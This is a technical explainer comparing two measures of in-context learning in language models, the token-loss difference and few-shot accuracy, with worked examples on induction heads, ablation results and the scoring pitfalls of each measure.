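# Two Meanings of In-Context Learning: Falling Loss on Later Tokens and Few-Shot Task Performance

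## What are the two things called in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in the text it is processing, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, can translate the fourth. The same model will also predict the tenth page of a story better if it is given the first nine. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning, but measure them differently.

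This has led to a dispute about mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning in large models might come from induction heads, small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They measured how much better a model predicts late words in a document than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea on twelve models by measuring how often a model solves a task after seeing ten worked examples. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered that score only about as much as disabling random heads, provided the experimenters spared those that also ranked high as "function-vector heads", whose outputs carry a compact encoding of the task. Disabling function-vector heads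 lowered the score a lot. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal between the two measures in three newer models with about three billion parameters.

### A few terms

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (English web text has roughly 1.4 tokens per word, though this depends on the model's vocabulary.) The main training teaches the model to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats. A lower loss means a better prediction. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss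 of 4.6 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, neural networks in which units called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A model with seven billion parameters may have about a thousand heads. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they disable it and run the model again to see what got worse. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a knockout experiment in genetics. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue, and a demonstration is a worked example within the prompt that includes both an input and its answer.

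### Where the two meanings come from

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied how loss depends on model size, data and computing power. They usually averaged the loss over a window of 1,024 tokens, but they also measured it at individual positions. For a given model, the loss falls roughly as a power law in position, so each doubling of the preceding text cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Larger models had steeper curves, which the team took as a sign that these models recognise patterns faster. Larger models also had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no context to use.

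Measuring loss at each position shows where transformers outperform LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time into a running memory. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of the window as well as transformers of equal size, but did worse on later tokens. The transformers' advantage therefore lay in how they used the preceding text, which an average over the window would not have shown. Kaplan and colleagues discussed these results as context dependence. They left open whether the power law reflects long-range correlations in language itself or something more general about the architecture and the way they trained it.

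The phrase "in-context learning" came four months later, from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. All ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper also co-wrote this one. To get good performance on a task, developers usually fine-tuned a model, adjusting its weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and they had to do this again for each new task. Brown and colleagues put the task into the prompt instead. They describe two nested loops. In the outer loop, training gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs while the model processes a single sequence, the model uses those skills to adapt to or recognise the task. They called the inner loop "in-context learning".

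Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt includes as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, so the demonstrations added about seven points. The researchers deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training, and they chose their terms to cover both.

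*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that the GPT-3 paper seems to define in-context learning in two ways. In one passage, the model works from an instruction, demonstrations or both. In another, the term is a synonym for the few-shot setting. Much later work defines the term by demonstrations. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) defines it as a paradigm in which language models learn tasks from only a few examples in the form of demonstrations, with an optional instruction. *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses the same wording, so this meaning is still in use.

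### Two short texts

The difference is easiest to see on examples. Here is a piece of an invented story:

> Ada Wrzosek took the room above the bakery in March. [Several hundred words follow.] On Friday the postman came up the stairs with a parcel for Ada

The next word is "Wrzosek". Suppose that at the first mention the model gave the first token of this surname a probability of about one in 50,000, which is a loss of 10.8 nats. At the second mention, with the earlier "Ada Wrzosek" in context, it might give a probability of 0.9, a loss of 0.1 nats. Measuring loss by position captures this drop of more than ten nats if the first mention comes early in the document and the second comes late. Few-shot accuracy does not measure it, because the story contains no task, demonstrations or query to score.

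Olsson and colleagues give a real example of this, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They compared a model's predictions before and after the short stretch of training in which induction heads form. Afterwards, the model was far better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times in the text. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. They present this single passage as an anecdote, but it shows that copying can improve some predictions and worsen others.

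The other text is a prompt:

> Peru → Lima, Kenya → Nairobi, Norway → Oslo, Japan →

Few-shot accuracy is the fraction of such prompts that the model continues with the correct answer, which here is "Tokyo". "Tokyo" appears nowhere in the prompt, and a mechanism that copied what came after the previous arrow would answer "Oslo". To answer correctly, the model has to infer the relation from the pairs and apply it to a new country, using what it learned about Japan in training.

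The usual loss measure compares the 50th token of a text with the 500th, so it can't be used on this prompt, which is far too short. Even with enough countries to fill 500 tokens, the average loss would mix the capitals with the arrows and commas, which soon become predictable in any list, and with the country names, which stay hard to guess however well the model has learned the task.

### Which of them should have the name?

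Both usages were established by 2022, when Olsson and colleagues compared them. (Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, first authors on the two 2020 papers, were both on the team, by then at the AI company Anthropic.) The team called few-shot learning the "micro" perspective, because it concerns specific tasks, and falling loss the "macro" perspective. They acknowledged that few-shot learning had drawn more attention because one model that does many tasks without fine-tuning changes the economics of the field. They still chose falling loss, because it seemed more general and let them measure how well a model learns on the fly without the result depending on which tasks they picked. They wanted the term to cover every way a model rapidly adapts to its context, including cases that nobody would describe as several "shots" of one task.

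They admitted that the definition fails to isolate specific behaviours of interest, and that falling loss is, in some sense, just what a sequence model is designed to produce. They also assumed, in passing, that general loss "on average correlates with these tasks".

Without that half-sentence, a finding about loss would not count as a finding about few-shot learning too. Brown and colleagues had given it some support by writing that loss correlates well with many downstream tasks, but they were describing a model's total loss. It does not follow that the part of the loss that context removes correlates with few-shot accuracy, and still less that a head responsible for one is responsible for the other. Kaplan and colleagues had been more careful, warning that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability and calling it important to investigate whether lower loss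 translates into better performance on relevant language tasks.

Olsson and colleagues looked for a more direct link. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the copying test for induction heads and also help with translation or sorting made-up phrases by pattern. They rated this as evidence of plausibility only, because it covers a few heads and tasks.

The loss-based meaning has a more recent defence that does not need the correlation. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, call the reduction in loss with growing context "the essence of ICL", and argue that next-token training is bound to produce it. The argument is short. The expected loss on a sequence of $L$ tokens is a sum with one term per position,

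$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L, \qquad c_\ell \ge h_\ell,$$

where $c_\ell$ is the model's expected loss at position $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about that token for an ideal predictor who has seen all the tokens before it. Training pushes the sum down, and the sum reaches its minimum only when every $c_\ell$ equals its $h_\ell$. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position (a "stationary" source), then $h_{\ell+1} \le h_\ell$, because an ideal predictor never does worse for having seen more. So the loss of a well-trained model cannot rise with position, and it falls wherever the older tokens are informative. Nothing in this depends on the model being a transformer.

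How much the context helps depends on the source. Earlier tosses of a biased coin don't help predict later ones, so there is no in-context learning. If a source emits zeros and ones but never two ones in a row, a single token of context provides all the benefit. Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on such sources and found that the loss at each position converged to the calculated curve.

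This argument convincingly explains why loss falls along a document, but it explains less about few-shot performance. Riechers and colleagues restrict it to sequences like those in the training data, and say that fully explaining how models adapt to other kinds is beyond the paper's scope. A prompt of ten country-capital pairs may not resemble the training data closely enough for the argument to apply. The argument also doesn't identify which attention heads are responsible.

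Yin and Steinhardt argue that "in-context learning" should refer to few-shot learning, for two reasons. They call this the conceptualisation that is "most standard in the literature", which the surveys support, and they found that the two measures depend on different heads. Olsson and colleagues' measure had been called the "in-context learning score", which could lead readers to mistake it for a measure of few-shot ability. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling it the token-loss difference. They also caution that in research on how models work internally, definitions that seem equivalent can lead to substantially different conclusions.

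The case for a separate label is strong whichever meaning one prefers, because the label describes the calculation without assuming either meaning. It does not show that Olsson and colleagues were wrong about what they measured. Researchers have followed the advice only in part. Kapl and colleagues describe later-token prediction and learning from demonstrations as "related but distinct measurements" and report both, but they still label the first "ICL-Score", with "token-loss difference" as an explanation.

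### The inclusive view

A third position is that both are cases of a broader phenomenon, so there is no need to choose between them. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that any kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions gives rise to some form of in-context learning.

"Non-trivially" here means that the best possible predictor that sees the whole history does better than the best possible one that sees only the current token and its position in the sequence. The second predictor sees the position so that the test excludes tasks such as reciting one fixed list, which requires knowing the position but no context. The source that never emits two ones in a row also fails the test, because the current token already contains all the information that helps predict the next one.

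On this view, few-shot learning is a narrow subset of in-context learning in which the useful relations happen to be parallel: Peru is to Lima as Kenya is to Nairobi. Lampinen and colleagues list many abilities outside it. Models follow plain instructions, translate better when the prompt says that a masterful translator is at work, and continue numerical time series, where no clear line separates inputs from answers. They also work out what pronouns refer to. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. To work this out, a reader has to bind properties to objects from the sentence and then use the binding. The most basic ability is memory, which means holding on to an item and reproducing it after a delay. Lampinen and colleagues concede that this hardly seems to count as learning, but note that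 a model trained to do it can store and reproduce items it never saw in training. The example of Ada Wrzosek's surname is near this basic kind of memory, while the capitals are a few-shot task.

Lampinen and colleagues remark that the loss measures of Kaplan's and Olsson's teams capture this broad range, since everything in the context that helps prediction affects them. This breadth is also a drawback, because when the measure changes, we can't tell from it which ability changed. They also point to the opposite problem in research on mechanisms, most of which studies few-shot learning alone. They suggest that the mechanisms behind different kinds of in-context learning may interact or interfere with one another.

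*Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning still more broadly, as the ability of any model to adapt to its context and learn from it, whatever the architecture or training objective. It presents this as a return to Brown and colleagues' original idea, which it reads as broad and says later work narrowed to transformers with next-token training. The GPT-3 paper is therefore now cited for both the narrowest common definition and one of the widest. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues' definition, the one in *Nested Learning* includes no test for when a model has adapted. This makes it hard to use in the dispute about heads, because an ablation can only show a loss of ability on a particular measure, which someone has to choose first.

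## What does each measurement record, and what does it miss?

Each measure reduces a model's behaviour on thousands of texts to one number. Several different changes in the model can alter that number, and some large changes don't affect it. We can identify both kinds of change from the formulas.

### The token-loss difference

Take $D$ documents, and let $\ell_{d,i}$ be the model's loss on token number $i$ of document $d$. Averaging over the documents gives the loss at position $i$, and the token-loss difference is the average at position 50 minus the average at position 500:

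$$L(i) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \ell_{d,i}, \qquad \Delta = L(50) - L(500).$$

With this sign convention, a higher value means a larger gain from context. Olsson and colleagues measured a difference of about 0.4 nats in their trained models. This means that the model gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$).

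Papers differ on the sign of the score. Olsson and colleagues formally define it as the 500th token's loss minus the 50th's, so a gain from context is negative, but elsewhere in the same paper they subtract in the opposite order and report positive amounts. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the formal definition so that higher is better. Kapl and colleagues do the same, but they use the mean loss at positions 40 to 60 minus the mean at positions 490 to 510, so that a spike at a single position doesn't distort the result.

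Olsson and colleagues describe their choice of tokens 50 and 500 as somewhat arbitrary. Their test texts were 512 tokens long, so token 500 is near the end, and by token 50 a reader can usually tell the language and kind of document. To see whether the choice mattered, they compared their large models again, using the last token of an 8,192-token window as the late position and trying many early ones. The score varied only slightly from model to model, whichever early position they used. They also plotted how steeply loss falls with the logarithm of position. Early in training, loss largely stopped falling after about token 50. After the short period in which induction heads form, it kept falling at later tokens. So the score's sudden rise during training is not a result of choosing those two positions.

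These checks support comparisons between models or between stages of training. The score still depends on the text and on which positions are compared, since a loss that keeps falling gives a larger difference over a wider gap. Yin and Steinhardt used 10,000 examples from the Pile, a large public text collection, while Kapl and colleagues used 10,000 educational web documents and dropped any that were too short to fill the model's context window. Models with different vocabularies also split text into tokens differently, so token 500 may fall at different places in the same document. A score of 0.4 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore be little evidence of which model uses context better.

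Starting at position 50 also leaves out whatever the model gained from the first 49 tokens, which can be a lot. In Olsson and colleagues' models, most of the advantage of large models over small ones appeared within the first ten tokens. This helps explain why the score was nearly the same at every model size.

### What the subtraction hides

The numbers in this table are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any model.

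| Case | Loss at 50 | Loss at 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Damage adds 0.5 at both positions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Damage adds 0.3 early and 0.1 late | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| All tokens start at 3.0; 30% of late ones become copyable and fall to 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.61 | 0.39 |

Suppose an experimenter disables a part that the model uses at every position, and the loss rises by 0.5 nats at both positions. This is serious damage, since the model now gives each actual next token about 40% less probability. But the score stays at 0.4, because the subtraction cancels anything that affects both positions equally.

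Kapl and colleagues disabled 9% of the heads in their three models and recorded the extra loss at each position. When they disabled the heads that ranked highest as function-vector heads, the extra loss largely levelled off after the early part of the text. When they disabled induction heads, it kept growing with position. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another removes most of the extra loss that is constant across positions and keeps the part that grows. So if disabling function-vector heads hardly changes the token-loss difference, this shows only that they contribute about as much to predicting text at token 50 as at token 500, and they may contribute a lot at both.

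Damaging a model can even raise the score. If the damage adds 0.3 nats to the early loss and 0.1 to the late loss, predictions get worse at both points, but the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw this in their small attention-only models (transformers with only attention layers), where disabling most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens in two ways, from what it learned in training and from the context. For example, an intact model that knows the phrase "Eiffel Tower" predicts "Tower" well at the first mention, so it has little room to improve at the second. If an ablation destroys that knowledge, its loss rises at the first mention, but it can still copy the second from the first, so the gap between early and late loss widens.

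For this reason, Kapl and colleagues warn that a change in the score can come from either window, and they report the two averages separately. The separate averages matter for one of their own models, a looped model, which runs the same block of layers more than once in each pass and so has fewer distinct weights than the ordinary model they compared it with. The looped model's loss fell more from early to late positions, which gave it the higher score. But its loss was above the ordinary model's throughout, including at the end of a 4,096-token text.

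Two models can also get the same score when one has done better relative to what is possible. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model's loss at position 50 keeps improving during training, and that reducing a lower loss by a fixed amount is probably harder. In an invented example, an ideal predictor has a loss of 2.0 at position 500. A model whose loss falls from 3.0 at position 50 to 2.6 at position 500 has closed 40% of the gap to that ideal. A better model whose loss falls from 2.5 to 2.1 has closed 80% of it, yet both score 0.4. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for natural text, so researchers can't correct the score this way, but they can report the loss at both positions alongside the difference.

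The last case in the table concerns which tokens improved. Let every token start at a loss of 3.0, and suppose that by position 500 the model can predict 30% of tokens by copying what followed the same token earlier. Their loss falls to 1.7 and nothing else changes. The average late loss is then

$$0.7 \times 3.0 + 0.3 \times 1.7 = 2.61,$$

and the score is 0.39. A different model might use the topic and style of a document to improve every late token by 0.39 nats, without copying anything, and it would get exactly the same score. The number alone can't separate these two models, though an experimenter can do so by scoring the copyable positions on their own. The example is simpler than real text, where some early tokens are copyable too. It does show that copying could account for a typical score by itself. This makes it less surprising that a measure built to cover all use of context should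 respond so strongly to heads that copy.

The score also compares losses on different tokens, the 50th and the 500th. If documents contain more titles and names at the start than later on, their early tokens will be harder to predict, and some of the difference in loss will reflect how people write documents. Averaging over thousands of documents doesn't remove this effect. It matters less when researchers use the same texts to compare a model with a damaged copy of itself, as they do in most of the experiments on heads.

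### Few-shot accuracy

For few-shot accuracy, the experimenter writes $k$ demonstrations of a task into the prompt, adds a query, and compares the model's answer $\hat y_n$ with the correct answer $y_n$. Over $N$ such prompts,

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_n = y_n\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't. Yin and Steinhardt used $k = 10$ and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of five points on a single task and about one point on the average of all nineteen (if the prompts are independent), so small differences on single tasks mean little.

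The formula doesn't specify how the model gives its answer. In some experiments the model writes freely, and the scorer checks for an exact match. In others the scorer picks the most probable label from a short permitted list, so the model can't fail by giving an answer that isn't on the list. The accuracy expected from guessing also differs between tasks, so for multiple-choice tasks Kapl and colleagues report $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level. On this scale, a raw accuracy of 60% becomes 20% with two options and about 47% with four.

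### Where a correct answer can come from

The simplest source is knowledge the model already had and would have shown without demonstrations. Researchers check for this by measuring $A_0$, the accuracy with an instruction but no demonstrations, and computing the gain $A_k - A_0$. On TriviaQA, for example, GPT-3 got most of its few-shot score without any demonstrations.

The gain can still overstate what the model learned from the prompt. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), one demonstration raised accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, and further demonstrations added little. One demonstration can't contain the answers to the other questions, so the model had most likely learned them during training and only needed the demonstration to identify the task. On a categorisation task in the same paper, accuracy rose slowly and passed 80% only after more than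 seven demonstrations, which looks more like learning from the prompt.

The best-known attempt to separate recognising a task from learning it is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 demonstrations. Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes had larger effects. With the standard way of scoring, performance was 5 to 16 points lower when the labels were random English words than when they were random labels from the proper set. Replacing the input sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Min and colleagues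 concluded that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the layout, and that the models relied little on which label went with which input.

That conclusion depends on the size of the model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, in which the model identifies a familiar task and relies on its training, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They tested models on 16 classification datasets, each in three versions. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so only task recognition could help. The third replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, reassigned them for each prompt, and gave no instruction, so the model could learn what each symbol meant only from the input-label pairs in the prompt.

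With random labels, accuracy was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, but stayed roughly flat as models grew or the prompt got longer. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved steadily. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct words. Two models can therefore have similar few-shot accuracy for different reasons, and a rise in accuracy with size may come mostly from task learning.

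Task recognition and task learning are less distinct than their names suggest. A model that learns "7 means a good review" learns a new label but still relies on a concept of good reviews that it formed in training. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping the demonstrations back onto familiar concepts could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

A harsher test reverses the labels in the prompt, so that they contradict what the model knows. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that the scoring has to change too. Answers are scored against the true labels when the prompt's labels are random, but against the reversed labels when they are flipped, so a model that correctly calls a hateful post "hate" is marked wrong. All the models in that paper learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, including two models with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion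 parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which flipped labels in sentiment and inference tasks, makes the opposite claim in its subtitle, that small models "cannot flip their labels". The two papers used different tasks, so the answer may depend on the task.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the same division inside the model. They scored each attention head on whether its output pushes the model towards the set of labels in general, or towards the correct label over the others. Largely different heads did the two jobs. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the heads that promote the whole set. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for that job, but only around the top 50% for picking the correct label. "Task recognition" is narrower here than in Pan and colleagues'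 work, because it covers finding the permitted labels but not using prior knowledge to choose among them. Even so, the result suggests one way that removing induction heads could lower few-shot accuracy without affecting how well the model has learned the mapping from inputs to labels.

### Format and repeated labels

Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected, such as "It's Tokyo" when the scorer expects "Tokyo", and demonstrations fix many such errors. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of models that take audio as input, scored format compliance separately from performance. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations left format compliance unchanged in all the main tasks but made speech transcription noticeably worse. The models thus picked up the format even from demonstrations whose content was wrong. Text models may behave differently, but the same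 method would work for them.

Researchers can also drop malformed answers, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* does by scoring only the queries on which the model gave a valid label. But each prompt is then scored on its own set of queries, and if the model tends to give malformed answers on hard queries, the measured accuracy will be too high.

A model can also answer correctly by repeating a label from the prompt. In a task with two equally common labels, a model that ignores the query and repeats either label at random scores 50%. If it scored near zero without demonstrations because it answered in words other than the labels, the demonstrations raise its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points even though it still ignores the query. Yin and Steinhardt allow for this by plotting, for each task, the accuracy of answers drawn at random from those the task uses.

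*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in a prompt can affect a model's answers. The main task was to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat, after eight demonstrations. With both labels in the prompt, six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51 to 86% of the time. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. The largest model's accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and zero with eight. Random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, but both labels still appeared in those prompts.

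Liu then used five nonsense words as labels. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers.

It is debatable whether these are mistakes. If every demonstration ends in "cat", then "always say cat" is a reasonable guess at the task, even though the answers are scored against a different one. Liu notes that an account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference would treat the identical labels as strong evidence for that guess. An accuracy of zero also doesn't mean that the model failed to work out the animal. Liu decoded the intermediate layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and found that, even with identical labels, the middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time before the upper layers overrode this.

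### Loss on the answer token

Few-shot accuracy gives no credit for near misses. A more gradual measure is the loss on the answer token, recorded as the experimenter adds demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{ans}}(k) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p\left(y_n \mid k \text{ demonstrations}, x_n\right),$$

where $x_n$ is the query. (For an answer of several tokens, one adds up their losses.) This quantity is intermediate between the other two. It has the same unit as the token-loss difference and responds to small changes in probability, but like accuracy it concerns only the answers to a chosen task.

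Nothing in the definitions forces answer-token loss and accuracy to move together. Here is an invented case, a film review whose correct label is "positive":

| | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Answer-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
| Four demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The loss has fallen by more than three nats because the model now predicts that the answer will be one of these two words. Yet scoring that compares only the two labels would mark the model right before the demonstrations and wrong after them. Exact-match scoring would mark it wrong both times, since without demonstrations some other word was more probable than either label. The model's answer can also change from wrong to right when the loss barely changes. If the probability of "positive", the correct label, goes from 0.49 to 0.51 while that of "negative"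 goes from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss falls by only 0.04 nats.

Much of the early drop in answer-token loss may therefore come from learning the format and the label set. One way to remove that part is to compare the correct label with its rival directly. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measure the margin,

$$m = \ln p(\text{correct label}) - \ln p(\text{other label}),$$

on prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". These words have no prior link to the sentences, so the model has to get the mapping from the prompt. A margin of 2 nats means that the model prefers the correct label by a factor of about seven, and a margin above zero means that it prefers the correct one at all. In the film review example, the margin falls from 0.69 to −0.11, in agreement with the two-label scorer and against the answer-token loss.

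A larger average margin is not always an improvement either. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that push against whichever label the model saw last. Disabling these heads nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

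## How do induction heads make later tokens easier to predict?

When a token appears again, an induction head predicts that whatever followed it earlier will follow it again. It needs a head in an earlier layer to do this, and researchers call the two heads together the induction circuit.

### The circuit on six tokens

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. This vector starts out representing the token at that position, and each layer adds information to it. For every attention head, the model computes three smaller vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$ is

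$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

The shares add up to one, and a good match between query and key gives a large share. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

Now take the text "Ada Wrzosek paid. Then Ada", and count the surname as a single token.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
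|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing (no earlier token) |
| 2 | Wrzosek | "came after Ada" |
| 3 | paid | "came after Wrzosek" |
| 4 | . | "came after paid" |
| 5 | Then | "came after the full stop" |
| 6 | Ada | "came after Then" |

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 2 then holds information about both its own token, "Wrzosek", and the one before it, "Ada".

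The induction head is in a later layer. At position 6, its query represents the current token, "Ada". Its keys represent the notes in the table's third column and are hardly affected by the tokens in the second. The query therefore matches position 2, where the note reads "came after Ada", and most of the attention goes there. Position 1 doesn't match, even though its token is "Ada".

The value at position 2 does represent the token there, "Wrzosek". The head's output raises that token's logit, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^b$. If the surname would otherwise have a probability of one in 50,000, adding 13 to its logit raises the probability to about 0.9. Several induction heads may contribute to this increase.

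A real model would probably split the surname into several tokens. The circuit then runs once for each token, and it can reproduce a whole repeated sentence in the same way. Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule works whatever the two tokens are, so the model doesn't need to have memorised which words follow which. If no earlier token matches, the head attends mostly to the first token of the text, which has little effect on the prediction.

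"Induction head" usually means the later of the two heads, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, uses the term for a whole transformer that performs the task.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this account on two-layer models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's real attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the reduction. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, preserved about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens preserved another 10%. The simple matching rule therefore explains most of the induction head's benefit in these small models, but about a quarter came from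 something other than either kind of match.

Some models build the circuit differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that copy.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

In the first layer, the key at position 2 can depend only on the token "Wrzosek" and its position, because no head has yet moved information there from the previous word. So a first-layer head can't distinguish a token that came after "Ada" from one that came after "Ben". It can do a cruder kind of copying, raising the probability of earlier tokens that often followed words like "Ada" in training, but this fails on a surname the model has never seen.

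Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a proof. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. They consider sequences of the form

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where each $f$ is a 0 or a 1, and every $e$ is 0 except for one, which is a question mark. The correct output at the end is the bit just after that earlier question mark. In a one-layer model, the attention that the last position pays to a bit doesn't depend on what stands before the bit. All the bits together therefore contribute the same thing to the output, wherever the question mark is. Since any of the $k$ bits might be the answer, this contribution has to preserve all of them.

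In a one-layer model, the number of heads $h$, the length of the vectors $m$ and the bits of precision $p$ limit the space for this information, so the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Two layers with one head each are enough, using vectors of fixed length and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The theorem applies to models that solve the task on every sequence, so a small one-layer model could still often predict correctly. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice for matching on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$.

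### The prefix-matching score

In a large model, researchers can't easily find this circuit by inspecting the weights, so they identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head can't score well by attending to words that seem likely to come next.

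The prefix-matching score measures the attention part. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again without the last one:

$$r_1\, r_2 \dots r_s\; r_1\, r_2 \dots r_{s-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token after the first copy. With four random words, the sequence might be "lamp seven crow if lamp seven crow". The score averages three attention shares: from the second "lamp" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "crow", and from the second "crow" to "if". If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.03 on 25 tokens followed by one repeat. Olsson's team used 25 random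 tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten such sequences.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without making the model more likely to output it. Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model with one billion parameters lowered the probability of the correct token. Olsson and colleagues had already noticed a few similar heads in their larger models, with good prefix matching but a negative score on a separate copying test. A paper that ranks heads by prefix matching alone may therefore include some that make copying less likely among its induction heads.

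A model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy. When Şahin's team trained models with a penalty on the prefix-matching pattern, the scores fell but the models still repeated random sequences. They had learned to attend one position later instead. This may work because a previous-token head copies information about the needed token to that position too.

### Why copying helps more at later positions

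The induction head can only help if the current token has appeared before, and this becomes more likely as the text gets longer. Suppose that a certain word makes up a fraction $f$ of all tokens and that its occurrences are independent. The chance that it has appeared at least once in the previous $t$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-f)^t.$$

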